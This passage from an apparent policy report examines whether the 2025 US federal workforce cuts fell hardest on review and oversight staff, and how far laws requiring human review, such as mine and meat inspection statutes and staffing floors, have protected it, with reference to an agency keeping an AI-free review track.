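Of these cases, FEMA's provides the strongest evidence that lost capacity caused a failure, because service collapsed when the contractors left and recovered when they came back. The halving of surge support earlier in the year was probably one of several causes. It made the helpline more dependent on the contractors, leaving it with less backup when their contracts ran out.

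## Who left in the 2025 US federal reductions, and whether review was cut first

Supporters of spare review capacity often also claim that efficiency drives cut review first. The US federal reductions of 2025 are a large test of this claim, because almost every big agency shrank in the same twelve months. The cuts came so close together that their dates reveal little, so a more useful test is whether each agency lost a larger share of its reviewers than of its other staff.

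### Why review would be an early target

In *Organizational Decline and Cutback Management* (1978), the classic account of cutbacks, the political scientist Charles Levine argued that a program can lose its funding because it is politically weak, whether or not it is wasteful. Managers who have to shrink an organisation can limit resistance by cutting programs that have little prestige or serve people with little power. By that reasoning, the five examiners on the hypothetical disability agency's AI-free track are vulnerable to cuts because they have no clients of their own.

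Managers who would rather not choose between units can cut all of them by the same percentage, which looks fair. Levine pointed out that this is hardest on the units that are already efficient. Suppose two offices each employ 100 people, but the first needs only 90 of them. A 10 percent cut removes only slack from the first office, while the second has to stop doing a tenth of its work. Offices that expect equal cuts therefore have a reason to hide some slack. An agency that openly labels five examiners as spare is an easier target for a budget office than one that spreads the same spare time across 100 employees.

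In a follow-up article, *More on Cutback Management* (1979), Levine added that a shrinking organisation tends to lose its most capable people, because they can most easily find work elsewhere. He also noticed that agencies build up analytic staff when money is plentiful, hardly use them, and then lose them when they need help deciding what to cut.

Officials also leave office before most rare failures happen. If a failure has a 5 percent chance of occurring each year, the chance of a four-year term without one is

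0.95⁴ ≈ 81%

In the earlier insurance example, a track cost $5 million a year and would avert $100 million of the loss from a failure. Closing it saves $20 million over four years. If the chance of failure is 5 percent a year, the expected extra loss is also $20 million, so on average the public neither gains nor loses. But the official who closes the track has an 81 percent chance of seeing only the saving. If the chance of failure were 10 percent a year, closing the track would on average cost the public twice what it saved, and the official would still have a 66 percent chance of finishing the term without a failure. At 5 percent a year, an appointee who stays for only two years has a 90 percent chance of leaving before a failure.

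### Who left, and who decided

GAO reported in June 2026 that 22 large agencies employed about 256,000 fewer people in January 2026 than at the end of 2024, a fall of 11.3 percent. About 378,000 people left and 127,000 joined. All 22 agencies shrank, 18 of them by more than a tenth. The last column of the table shows each agency's hires in 2025 divided by its departures.

| Agency | Staff, December 2024 | Staff, January 2026 | Change | Hires per 100 departures |
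|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security | 231,337 | 229,342 | −0.9% | 92 |
| Veterans Affairs | 480,075 | 445,256 | −7.3% | 51 |
| Social Security Administration | 57,952 | 49,988 | −13.7% | 1 |
| Agriculture | 91,047 | 74,956 | −17.7% | 24 |
| Treasury | 117,063 | 86,461 | −26.1% | 13 |
| Office of Personnel Management | 3,037 | 2,006 | −33.9% | 15 |
| Education | 4,273 | 2,326 | −45.6% | 10 |
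| All 22 agencies | 2,268,585 | 2,012,614 | −11.3% | 34 |

Of the people who left, 83 percent retired or resigned, including those who took deferred resignation. Agencies dismissed or removed another 14 percent. They laid off fewer than 2 percent through reductions in force, nearly all of them at Education, Health and Human Services, and State. Most of the losses therefore depended on who was willing to go rather than on a judgement about which functions were spare. An offer of paid leave is worth most to someone who was about to retire or already had another job in view. At an agency that uses AI tools, the people close to retirement are often the ones who learned to do the work without those tools.

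The government did decide which agencies could replace the people they lost. Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs each lost about 12 percent of their staff in 2025. Much of Homeland Security's work was exempt from the hiring restrictions, and it replaced nearly all of those who left, while Veterans Affairs replaced about half. The Social Security Administration, which most resembles the hypothetical agency, lost 8,146 people and hired 91.

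These totals can't show whether reviewers left in greater numbers than their colleagues. GAO's tables divide staff into broad occupational groups, such as professional or clerical, and list parts of an agency separately only if they have more than 10,000 employees. An examiner who makes decisions and one who checks them would fall into the same group. Deep cuts to small offices may also barely change the totals. Homeland Security's headcount hardly fell, although the department moved to close three of its internal watchdog offices.

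Agencies could also turn down some resignations. GAO reported in February 2026 that agencies had approved deferred resignations for about 144,000 employees by mid-2025, but only about 129,000 of them left under the program that year. Some employees withdrew, and agencies cancelled other approvals to avoid critical vacancies.

Defense Department managers had a say in who left. According to GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026), the department approved 73 percent of applications for the government-wide offer and 78 percent for its own version. Its finance and accounting service kept three people in the first round because their jobs supported audits. The department had agreed to exempt such work for units that still have to obtain a clean audit opinion by 2028, so managers in those units had a reason to refuse applications.

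When the Defense Department froze hiring, it exempted whole occupations, including physicians and pharmacists, but not contract auditors, who check what suppliers charge. Between March and August 2025, the Defense Contract Audit Agency asked repeatedly for permission to hire them and obtained some exemptions. Putting doctors ahead of auditors is easy to defend, but it also supports Levine's theory, because patients notice a missing doctor sooner than taxpayers notice a missing auditor.

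The freeze probably shrank the department more than the resignation offers did. About 46,200 civilians left under the two offers in 2025, while the department hired about 59,500 fewer people than in an average year. The department also had little time to consider which jobs mattered. Space Force officials told GAO that the application window was too short for proper planning. About 550 Army employees said they had never applied to resign. Officials said the list of applicants may have wrongly included people who had replied to the government-wide offer email only with a question or an out-of-office message.

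### New staff and their right to a hearing

Probationary employees, most of them in their first year or two in a job, were easier to dismiss. In GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2026), which covers 11 agencies with health or safety missions, 19 percent of probationary staff left in 2025, compared with 15 percent of all staff. At the Energy Department the figures were 34 and 19 percent, while at Defense both were about 14 percent. Nearly four in five of the probationary staff who left resigned or retired, and agencies dismissed or laid off fewer than one in five.

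A four-point gap is too small to suggest that agencies lost a generation of recruits. But an agency can't build a reserve by training newer staff if it loses them and may not hire replacements.

The same GAO report describes a loss of review that staff counts don't show. The Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent body, used to hear some appeals from dismissed probationary employees. An April 2025 executive order revoked some of these appeal rights. In December, OPM proposed to decide such appeals itself, on narrow grounds and usually from the written record alone. OPM says there is no right to appeal until it issues a final rule.

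OPM would be a less independent reviewer than the board, because it runs federal personnel policy. It may also struggle with the extra work, since in 2025 it lost 1,266 people, equal to half its average workforce for the year, and hired 195. Taking on appeals would give OPM more to do, so its staffing problems don't explain the proposal.

### The Education Department's civil rights office

The Education Department used layoffs on a large scale, which gave managers far more control over who lost their jobs. Its Office for Civil Rights investigates complaints that schools and colleges with federal funding have discriminated, for example by race, sex or disability. The office's investigators are often the first federal officials to examine a complaint, so they resemble inspectors more than second reviewers, and their review capacity isn't spare.

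In March 2025 the Department of Education announced that it would lay off 299 of the roughly 575 staff in its Office for Civil Rights and close seven of the office's 12 regional branches. The other five took over the cases. According to GAO's *Department of Education Office for Civil Rights* (January 2026), about 1,250 people across the department faced layoffs. The department had 4,273 employees at the end of 2024. About 52 percent of the civil rights staff received notices, compared with roughly 26 percent of everyone else. This is some of the clearest evidence from 2025 that a planned cut fell more heavily on reviewers.

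The Education Department's civil rights, student aid and research offices together accounted for about 70 percent of its planned layoffs. In the same month, the President ordered the education secretary to work towards closing the whole department. The layoffs therefore don't prove that the department picked civil rights staff because they were reviewers.

On 21 March the department put the 299 on paid leave and barred them from working. It intended to dismiss them in June, but a federal court stopped it. In September it brought 85 people back, then soon put them on leave again. At the end of that month, an appeals court lifted the order protecting the employees' jobs. During the government shutdown in October, the department sent layoff notices to another 137 people. If every notice had taken effect, about 60 employees would have been left.

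Congress cancelled the October layoffs in a stopgap spending law in November. By then, 52 of the original 299 had left. In December the department recalled the other 247, though officials said they still intended to dismiss them later. In early January 2026 it withdrew all the layoffs in the office and restored people to their positions.

GAO calculated that the department spent between $28.5 million and $38 million on pay and benefits for people it had barred from working. If it had dismissed them in June as planned, it would have spent between $8.25 million and $11 million. Court orders blocked the dismissals, and that delay accounts for most of the cost, but the department could have let these people work in the meantime.

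The White House had told agencies to document the expected costs and savings of their layoffs. Education officials said they had done the analysis but had described it to the White House budget office only orally. Without a written estimate, GAO could not tell whether the cut would have saved money even if everything had gone smoothly.

The effect on complainants is harder to judge. Between 11 March and 23 September 2025, the office received 9,269 complaints and resolved 7,072, so it fell behind by almost 2,200. From late June its caseload grew by about 98 cases a week. Officials nevertheless told GAO that the office had kept up with its workload without the missing staff.

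The office dismissed 6,353 of the complaints it resolved, or 90 percent. The dismissal rate had been rising for years before the office lost half its investigators. In an earlier GAO study, dismissals made up 49 percent of resolved complaints in the 2010–11 school year and 81 percent in 2019–20. At the 2019–20 rate, the office would have dismissed about 625 fewer complaints in those six months of 2025. The comparison is rough because the earlier figures come from a study of bullying in schools and may cover a narrower range of complaints.

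A high dismissal rate may also be legitimate. The office's manual lists more than 15 grounds for dismissal, such as the complainant withdrawing or another agency taking the case, and the office has attributed past increases to changes in its guidance. The total therefore doesn't show how many people had a sound complaint that nobody investigated. To find out, someone would have to reread a random sample of the dismissed complaints, as the hypothetical agency's five examiners do with claims.

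GAO recommended that the department work out and document the full costs and savings. The department refused, saying the matter was moot because it had withdrawn the layoffs. It added that litigation had limited how far it could take part in the audit. GAO answered that the department had already spent the money, and that a proper estimate would help if it tried layoffs again.

### What agencies expected AI to cover

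In May 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that an "AI boom" would make up for at least some of the staff leaving the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), according to FedScoop's *IRS cuts may mean agency’s ‘AI efforts will not succeed,’ GAO says*. But the IRS was also losing the people it needed to build and run AI tools. Its chief information officer said it shed about 40 percent of its IT staff that year, according to Government Executive's *IRS faces AI skills gaps after pushing tech talent out, watchdog finds* (2026).

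GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit published that March, reports that the IRS research unit lost 63 people who had worked on AI full-time or part-time, about a tenth of its staff. Some were specialists whom the agency dismissed because they were still on probation. It later rehired some of them, but others had already found work elsewhere. A team that tested new tools for the chief technology officer lost half its staff and paused or suspended 10 of its 11 projects.

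The team that oversaw the agency's use of AI lost an even larger share of its staff and contractors, over three-quarters. It kept the list of AI tools in use and helped other units follow the rules for them. A few resignations are enough to cause such a loss in a small team, so it doesn't prove that anyone singled out oversight. But it left fewer people to check the tools while the Treasury was telling its IT units to use more of them. GAO warned that the IRS might deploy AI without the resources to make sure staff used it responsibly.

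The IRS also needs people to act on what its tools produce. In most of its fraud and compliance tools, the software assigns a risk score or recommends an audit, and an official decides whether to go ahead. One official told GAO that the agency might not deploy a model for choosing which tax returns to audit, because it might no longer have anyone to do the audits. Fewer audits would also mean fewer known results to train the next model on, so cutting reviewers can make a tool worse as well as leave it unchecked.

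The agency agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations, and in February 2026 it brought back a requirement that a group of experts review high-impact uses of AI. It was still under a hiring freeze, and its short-term hiring plans focused on customer support and audits.

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) better supports the view that an agency can manage with fewer people. It completed a record 3 million disability claims in fiscal year 2025, MeriTalk reports, and the average processing time fell from 141.5 days to 80.7. The department also reported accuracy of 94.02 percent, its highest twelve-month rate in two years. Officials credited automation. They told lawmakers that humans made the final decisions and that wider use of AI had not led to more errors, which Democrats disputed, according to Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026).

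The accuracy figure is close to the rate that The War Horse reports for decisions on individual medical issues. One claim may contain several issues, so the share of claims that are entirely right is lower. If every claim has three issues and each issue has a 6 percent chance of a mistake, only about 83 percent of claims will be entirely right. The War Horse reports 84 percent for whole claims. VA has missed its 98 percent target for individual issues for more than a decade, so neither AI nor the recent cuts created the problem.

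VA measures accuracy by having quality reviewers check a sample of decided claims. These reviewers know what the first employee decided, so they are less independent than the five examiners would be. Still, their reviews are the department's best evidence that it can safely do more with fewer people. If VA cut these reviewers too, it could still report faster decisions but would have less evidence that those decisions were correct.

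At a House hearing in July 2026, VA's acting deputy chief information officer, Robert Orifici, said a trained employee decides every disability claim. Nikki Budzinski, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, replied that the loss of 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025 made this harder. FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* reports that she also said the AI tools often produced incorrect information and some examiners felt more like an "unpaid software tester". Both could be right, because a trained employee can sign every decision without having enough time to check the file.

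Orifici's assurance also did not cover every benefit. VA has automated some decisions on payments to families of veterans who died from service-connected conditions. GAO's chief scientist testified at the same hearing that VA's inspector general had found legal or procedural problems in almost all the automated decisions and letters (Thomas, 2026, *VA Disability Benefits*). FedScoop reports that 8,000 of them left out findings in the claimant's favour and summarised the evidence incompletely.

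This automation may not have involved AI, but an AI-free track should find faults of this kind. The fault recurred across thousands of cases, and an internal watchdog discovered it by checking them from outside the normal process. The department will need more such checks if its plans go ahead. Thomas notes that VA had 367 uses of AI in December 2025, up from 229 in 2024, and expects generative AI to be able to make preliminary decisions on disability claims.

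Rojas, the Agriculture Department official who called a human in the loop "untenable", blamed a shortage of both staff and contract support. Will reports that Rojas would let AI agents work unattended only if the department had a strong risk management framework and had analysed and protected its networks. Those conditions wouldn't help anyone find a wrongly refused benefit claim.

Some officials expect AI to replace people. James Wolff, chief information officer of the National Nuclear Security Administration, said he would "absolutely" reduce staff as AI made the agency more efficient, according to FedScoop's *Nuclear agency's top IT official says AI gains will lead to workforce cuts*. But in December 2025 Greg Barbaccia, the federal government's chief information officer, told FedScoop that he had yet to see technology entirely displace anyone. If he was right, the 2025 departures had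 other causes, and agencies were turning to AI to cope with them.

### Thrift or an unwelcome watchdog

The evidence from 2025 only partly supports the claim that governments cut review first. Resignations and hiring freezes reduced staff in most kinds of work, and nobody counted reviewers separately. The Education Department, where managers chose whom to lay off, cut its civil rights office more than average. The Defense Department protected a few people in audit jobs but not most of their colleagues.

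GAO, which reviews the work of the whole executive branch, is a counterexample to the claim that governments always cut review first. In June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee proposed cutting GAO's budget from about $812 million to about $415 million, but Congress kept it at about $812 million for fiscal year 2026. GAO's budget for 2027 was still unsettled at the end of November 2026.

Levine's theory can explain why GAO kept its money. GAO's clients are the members of Congress who vote on its budget, and more than 30 of them had asked for the June 2026 figures on departures. GAO can also cite the hundreds of billions of dollars in savings it credits to its recommendations.

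Working for Congress does not always protect an office from cuts. In 1995 the new Republican majority closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress had created in 1972 to explain scientific and technical questions to its committees. The office had about 140 staff and a budget of around $22 million. It is a loose comparison, because the office advised lawmakers and did not review individual decisions, but its critics made the familiar argument that other bodies could do the same work. Closing it saved about 1 percent of what Congress spent on itself, which suggests that a low budget is not enough to protect a small unit. The same Congress also cut GAO's budget by about a quarter over two years.

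The new majority had promised to cut Congress's own spending, and closing a whole office was a visible way to do it. Some Republicans also resented the office's criticism of President Reagan's missile defence plans. Saving money seems the stronger motive, but the two are hard to separate when the same people hold both views. The motive for the 2025 proposal to halve GAO's budget is similarly unclear, because it came a few weeks after GAO found that the administration was unlawfully withholding money for electric vehicle chargers.

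Saving money is a less plausible motive for a dismissal when the post stays in the budget. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, but their offices remained and other people took over their duties. The Education Department gave efficiency as the purpose of its cuts, but it had no written estimate of the savings and paid staff for months not to work. This gives little support to a cost-saving motive, though haste could explain it as easily as hostility to civil rights enforcement.

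An agency that wants to protect an AI-free track has to consider why officials might want to close it. Proof that the five examiners earn back their cost may persuade an official who wants to save money, but one who finds their reports embarrassing may want to close the track because it works.

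## Laws that require human review, and how far they held

A law may protect reviewers even from an official who wants to remove them because they do their job well. American laws protect review in five main ways, which the table applies to the hypothetical disability agency's AI-free track, from the weakest wording to the strongest.

| What the law requires | What it would say about the track | What managers could still do |
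|---|---|---|
| An office must exist | The agency shall have an AI-free track | Keep one examiner |
| The office must perform a function | The track shall re-decide claims without AI | Re-decide ten claims a year |
| It must inspect at a set frequency | The track shall re-decide 2,000 claims a year | Hurry through them |
| It must keep a minimum staff | The track shall have at least five examiners | Fail to fill vacancies |
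| An output is invalid without a human check | No refusal counts until a person has decided the claim from the evidence | Sign without reading |

The ranking depends on how much each law leaves to managers. The evidence, which again comes from comparable staff, does not always follow it.

### The Homeland Security watchdogs

Congress put three watchdog offices inside the Department of Homeland Security. The Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties investigates complaints that the department has violated people's rights. One ombudsman helps people who have problems with visa or work permit applications. Another, created in 2019, handles complaints from immigration detention. Like the five examiners, these offices reviewed other people's work from outside, but they relied mainly on complaints rather than a random sample.

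On 6 March 2025 the department asked the Office of Personnel Management to approve a "100% RIF" (reduction in force) of the offices, saying their functions did not advance its national security mission. Just over 300 employees received layoff notices on 21 March and had to stop work the same day. A spokeswoman, Tricia McLaughlin, said the offices had obstructed immigration enforcement and often acted as "internal adversaries that slow down operations".

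The February 2025 order on workforce optimization told agencies to begin with offices whose functions no law requires, so these three should have been among the last to be cut. Public Citizen's *Combined Reply in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief for three nonprofits that sued over the closures, says that the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, had a list of the offices' legal duties when she approved the layoffs. The brief, which gives one side's account, reports that the department now concedes that Congress created the offices and gave each specific functions. The secretary may reorganise the department, but the law forbids her to abolish a unit "established or required to be maintained by statute".

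Judge Ana Reyes held hearings in May. On May 23, the day the dismissals were due to take effect, she refused to stop them but ordered the department to announce that the offices remained open (Public Citizen, *Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights v. DHS*). The department posted a notice, quoted in Government Executive's *DHS says it won't eliminate oversight offices but is still pursuing layoffs*, that each office "continues to exist and will perform its statutorily required functions", but it went ahead with the layoffs.

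Ronald Sartini, an official who then helped run all three offices, described their staffing in a deposition that December. The figures below come from *Denouncing Into the Void* (Isacson, Cuéllar Torres and Horan, 2026), a report by two organisations that monitor human rights at the Mexican border. The figures exclude the offices' shared leadership.

| Office | Staff before 21 March 2025 | Staff in December 2025 |
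|---|---|---|
| Civil rights and civil liberties | 147 | 2 employees and 25 to 30 contractors |
| Detention ombudsman | 118 | 5 |
| Citizenship and immigration ombudsman | 40 | 2 |

*The Guardian* read the court records as showing about 40 people in the civil rights office, according to a timeline in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported*. Most of them were contractors on either count. The department lost less than 1 percent of its total staff over roughly the same period, so a general shortage of money or people doesn't explain cuts of 73 to 96 percent in three small offices.

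The department denies abolishing anything. In court, it described the events as a layoff followed by a "realignment" towards the duties the law requires, and said that hiring took time and that shutdowns and stopgap funding had held it back. Sartini called five people "feasible" for overseeing detention and pointed out that they had already completed 22 inspections. The documents from March support the nonprofits' version better. The layoff notices referred to each office's "dissolution", and the department began working out which duties the law required only after Noem had approved the layoffs. Two months later it planned for 20 full-time employees in the civil rights office, ten times as many as it had in December.

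Case managers from the detention ombudsman's office used to visit detention centres every week or two, and detainees could complain to them in person. After the layoffs, detainees had to use a web form in English, which had brought in 2.2 percent of the office's complaints in fiscal year 2023. The office received 280 complaints in the next nine months, about 3 percent of what it would have received at the 2023 rate. Sartini attributed the drop mainly to the missing case managers. Cutting staff at an office that depends on complaints can therefore reduce the number it receives, and a budget office could mistake that drop for a reduced need for the office.

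The ombudsman's office closed altogether in May 2026. NPR's *DHS blames funding lapse for shutdown of internal detention oversight* (2026) quotes the department as saying that it had not shut the office and that "Congress did", by passing a spending law without money for it. But NPR notes that the law did not order the closure and that the statute that created the office is still in force. The department had also planned for the closure a year earlier. Mother Jones' *Immigrants are dying in ICE detention* (2026) reports that the department's budget request for fiscal year 2026 described the office, which had a $28 million budget in 2025, as "eliminated in its entirety".

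The nonprofits have so far won little in court beyond the public notices. Judge Reyes denied their request for a preliminary injunction as moot in July 2025, after the department said it would keep the offices. Democracy Forward, which represents the nonprofits, reports in *Challenging the Department of Homeland Security's Abolishment of Three Key Civil Rights* that she declined to reconsider on 27 March 2026. The nonprofits had asked for a final judgment in January, and the case was still under way when the ombudsman's office closed.

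Because the law required the office to exist, the department withdrew the word "dissolution" and hired a few people. But the law set no minimum size, so an office of five people was enough to comply.

### A duty to perform a function

The three offices also had statutory duties, such as reviewing complaints and recommending changes. The department argued that the statutes do not specify how many complaints to review or how quickly. The nonprofits replied that the department may decide how thoroughly to do the work but must still do it.

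Between 21 March and 12 December 2025, the civil rights office received 5,989 complaints and opened its own investigation into 253, or 4.2 percent. The timeline gives a historical rate of about 20 percent. Part of the drop in the rate came from a surge in complaints, since the office used to process only about 3,000 a year. A fifth of 3,000 is 600 investigations, and 253 in under nine months is a rate of nearly 350 a year, so the number of investigations fell by roughly 40 percent, much less than the number of staff. This comparison doesn't measure quality, though. The office sent more than twice as many complaints to the agencies they were about as it investigated itself, and it no longer required those agencies to report back. It had issued no memos recommending changes since the layoffs. The detention ombudsman had issued no recommendations either, compared with 36 in 2023.

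A judge would find it hard to say when this stops counting as performing the function. *Not Our Job Anymore*, an article in the immigration newsletter Migrant Insider, quotes Judge Reyes as saying it was not within her "purview or ability to determine" how effective the reorganised offices would be.

The same uncertainty arose on a larger scale at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders. After a district judge blocked mass layoffs there in March 2025, an appeals court allowed the bureau to dismiss employees if it first made a "particularized assessment" that it could perform its legal duties without them. Within a week the bureau sent layoff notices to almost 1,500 of its roughly 1,700 staff. Courts blocked the layoffs again. In August a panel of three appeals judges sided with the bureau, partly because the challengers had objected to a general shutdown rather than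 to specific final decisions. The full appeals court set that ruling aside in December and reheard the case on 24 February 2026. It had not ruled when Public Citizen filed its brief three days later. Its decision would also bind Judge Reyes.

In July 2025 the Supreme Court lifted two orders that had blocked layoffs elsewhere. On July 8 it let agencies carry out plans under the February workforce order. It said the order was probably lawful but took no view on any agency's plan. On July 14 it let the Education Department dismiss nearly 1,400 people while a lawsuit continued, and gave no reasons. Neither decision settled whether the layoffs were legal. But interim decisions like these can matter more than the final ruling, because experienced reviewers find other jobs while they wait for it.

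Challengers have done better when a law gives particular people a right to the service. A coal miner with black lung disease sued the Department of Health and Human Services after it laid off the staff who ran a screening programme for miners. The law entitles miners to chest X-rays and lets those with signs of the disease move to less dusty work. In May 2025 a federal judge in West Virginia ordered the department to bring the staff back. The programme had stopped and the miner was entitled to it, so she did not have to decide how much screening was enough.

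The Freedom of Information Act gives anyone who requests government records a similar right to sue. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention closed the office that handled such requests, a watchdog group sued on two grounds. Law&Crime's *Trump-appointed judge allows lawsuit challenging FOIA office closure to move forward* reports that the judge dismissed the claim based on general administrative law but let the group continue towards a trial on its claim that the closure amounted to a policy of violating the records act. In June 2025 he refused to order the agency to reopen the office as an emergency measure, and he has not ordered it to do so since. For the disability agency, this suggests that a duty to re-decide claims would be easier to enforce if a claimant could demand an unaided decision on her own claim.

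A law can also strengthen a functional duty by comparing the office with its own past. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Congress forbade the Department of Homeland Security to "substantially" reduce FEMA's functions, and left decisions about staffing levels to FEMA. In late 2025, senior department officials told FEMA's leaders to plan for a 50 percent staff cut, over the objections of FEMA supervisors. Judge Susan Illston ruled on 11 September 2026 that the plan was unlawful, and wrote that the number "appears as if pulled from thin air" (Los Angeles Times' *Federal judge rules Trump administration plan for 50% FEMA staffing cuts was unlawful* (2026)).

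That wording gave the judge a baseline to compare the plan with, which the watchdogs' statutes don't provide. It is less clear whether the law saved any jobs, because the department never fully carried out the plan, new leaders had begun rehiring before the ruling, and thousands of employees had already left. Judge Illston told the two sides to work out a remedy instead of ordering one herself.

### Mines that inspectors must visit four times a year

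The Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 is more specific about how much review is required. Inspectors must examine every underground mine "in its entirety" at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice. Mines that release a lot of explosive gas need additional spot inspections, as often as every five working days for the gassiest. Inspectors may not give the operator advance notice. This is the closest existing equivalent to fixing the number of claims in the disability agency's sample, although a mine inspector is usually the first official to look at a hazard rather than the second.

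In November 2007 the Labor Department's inspector general reported that the Mine Safety and Health Administration had not completed the legally required inspections at 107 of the country's 731 underground coal mines, about one in seven, in fiscal year 2006. The number of inspectors had fallen while the number of mines had grown. The inspector general blamed limited resources and managers who had not given inspections enough priority.

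The inspector general could check whether the four required inspections had taken place by counting them, without a judge's ruling. After a run of fatal accidents, embarrassment over the missed inspections led the agency to announce that it would complete every one. It hired inspectors, paid for overtime and moved staff between districts, and it reported full compliance for fiscal year 2008. By contrast, the law set no minimum number of investigations for the civil rights office, so an inspector general could not have identified a shortfall by counting them.

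A required inspection frequency guarantees visits, but not that inspectors will notice hazards. In April 2010 an explosion killed 29 miners at Upper Big Branch, a West Virginia mine that federal inspectors had visited often. Their agency's internal review found that they had overlooked serious hazards, including inadequate control of explosive coal dust, and linked some of the failures to inexperience after earlier staff losses. An independent panel thought that proper enforcement might have prevented the disaster. The disability agency could likewise meet a quota of 2,000 claims with examiners who no longer knew how to evaluate the evidence.

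The law also failed to keep regular mine inspections going when money ran out. During the government shutdown of October 2013, the mine agency suspended them and concentrated on the mines it considered most dangerous. Three coal miners died in separate accidents on three consecutive days that month, though an inspector might not have prevented any of the deaths.

Miners and their representatives can ask for an inspection if they believe there is a violation or an imminent danger. This helps enforce individual visits, but gives them little power over how many inspections the agency carries out in total. Families have sometimes sued after miners have died. In 2013, in a case about a fire that killed two men at the Aracoma mine, West Virginia's highest court held that a private inspector could be liable for a death caused by a negligent inspection. The ruling mattered because federal law lets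 people sue the government over its employees' negligence only where a private person would be liable. But the prospect of paying damages years later gives the government little incentive to fill inspector posts.

### Staffing floors and bans on layoffs

Agencies can fall short of a legal minimum number of staff, even though it may seem like firmer protection than a minimum number of inspections. For several years up to fiscal year 2016, Congress required the Border Patrol to keep at least 21,370 agents, but that year it had 19,828, about 7 percent too few. Border agents are not reviewers, but the case is useful because neither the President nor Congress was trying to shrink the force. Agents left faster than the agency could recruit and train new ones, and the law could not compel anybody to take the job. It also gave nobody outside the government an obvious way to enforce the minimum.

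A disability agency required to keep at least five unaided examiners could fail in the same way if it had let their skills disappear elsewhere. The requirement also wouldn't govern how the examiners spend their time, so managers could still temporarily assign them to the backlog.

In November 2025 Congress tried to protect jobs across the government by banning layoffs. Section 120 of Public Law 119-37, the stopgap funding law that ended that autumn's shutdown, prohibited agencies from using federal money to "initiate, carry out, implement, or otherwise notice" a reduction in force until 30 January 2026. It also cancelled the layoffs that agencies had announced during the shutdown and required them to return those employees to their previous positions.

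Agencies withdrew the shutdown notices but disputed what else the ban covered. The State Department had sent layoff notices to almost 250 foreign service officers in July and planned to complete the layoffs in December. It argued that section 120 did not apply because the process had begun before the shutdown. Judge Illston disagreed, since completing a layoff means carrying it out, and she ordered several agencies, including State and Education, to reverse layoffs they had completed after the shutdown began. The unions that sued could point to a dated notice and a prohibited act. Unlike the challengers at Homeland Security and the consumer bureau, they did not have to prove that any office was too small for its duties.

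But section 120 lasted only 11 weeks and came too late for the Homeland Security watchdogs. It also addressed the least common way staff left, and did not stop agencies from encouraging resignations or refusing to replace people.

Congress addressed staffing more directly in the full-year spending law it enacted on 3 February 2026. The law requires the Education Department and HHS each to support the staffing levels needed to carry out their statutory responsibilities in a timely manner. This covers losses through resignations and hiring freezes as well as layoffs, but unlike the Border Patrol's floor, it sets no number. Each department makes the first estimate of how many people it needs, and a court asked to overrule that estimate would face the same difficulty as Judge Reyes.

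Before the clauses took effect, Education had reversed some cuts in its civil rights office, and HHS had reversed some at its occupational safety institute, which runs the miners' screening programme. The clauses therefore cannot have required these reversals, though section 120, lawsuits or the negotiations over the spending law may have contributed to them. Education also kept handing the daily running of some programmes to other departments under interagency agreements, which it could present as a way of meeting its responsibilities with fewer staff of its own.

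The clauses probably still applied at the start of fiscal year 2027, because a stopgap law normally carries over the conditions attached to the previous year's money. But by the end of November 2026, no full-year law had renewed them. A protection in an annual spending law has to be renegotiated every year, whereas the mine inspection rule has been in force since 1977.

### Meat that nobody can sell without an inspector

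Under the Federal Meat Inspection Act, a government inspector must examine animals before slaughter and the carcasses afterwards. A company may not sell meat across state lines unless the meat has passed inspection, with a few exceptions such as animals slaughtered for their owners. A similar law covers poultry. If the inspector doesn't come to work, the plant cannot legally operate.

In early 2013, automatic budget cuts threatened to put all of the roughly 8,400 inspectors on unpaid leave for up to 15 days. The Agriculture Department warned that about 6,300 plants would have to stop work and that the industry would lose more than $10 billion in production. The department had an incentive to overstate the loss, but even a much smaller one would have been far larger than the savings. Meat companies lobbied alongside the inspectors' union, and Senators Mark Pryor, a Democrat from Arkansas,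 and Roy Blunt, a Republican from Missouri, led the effort in the Senate. Congress moved $55 million to the inspection service from building maintenance and school kitchen equipment grants, and no inspector had to go on leave.

The two senators represented states with large poultry and livestock industries, which wanted inspectors because of how the law is worded. A company that might otherwise complain about inspections loses sales on the first day without an inspector. The loss falls on a few thousand businesses that know what caused it and have trade associations to complain for them. These businesses also want their competitors to face the same inspection, and many foreign buyers insist on it. A mine, however, can usually keep producing if its inspector misses a visit. The October 2013 shutdown interrupted regular mine inspections, but meat inspectors stayed at work.

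The detention ombudsman also had some support in the industry it monitored. A medical official at GEO Group, which runs detention centres, said the ombudsman's staff had been "very helpful in efficiently resolving medical needs", according to a declaration cited by Public Citizen. But GEO could hold detainees whether or not the office existed, so it had much less reason than a slaughterhouse to fight for the office's budget.

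A law that requires a human check also creates pressure to make the check as quick as possible. In the late 1990s the Agriculture Department tested a system in which slaughter plants' own workers sorted good carcasses from bad while federal inspectors watched. The inspectors' union sued, and in 2000 an appeals court ruled that the law required more, because the government would be "inspecting people not carcasses". The department then put an inspector at a fixed point on each line to look at every carcass after the workers had sorted them, and the court accepted this in 2002.

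An examiner who signs AI drafts is in a similar position to the inspector at the end of that line. She looks at each case only after someone or something else has sorted it. Her review would probably satisfy a law that merely requires a human decision. To protect an AI-free track, a law would have to bar her from seeing the tool's output.

The law would also have to make a missing check hurt a party with enough influence to get it restored. If the disability agency could not approve a new claim without an unaided decision, a shortage of examiners would leave claimants waiting, and they have far less influence than meat companies. If instead the agency could not end existing payments without an unaided decision, the shortage would cost the agency money. An unaided examiner can decide about 33 claims a month. If the payments were $1,500 a month each, one vacancy would cost the agency up to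 $50,000 in the first month and more as cases piled up, so the budget office would want the post filled. It would also want the examiner to agree that the payments should end, which is a good reason to have somebody else check her accuracy.

### Rules written for AI

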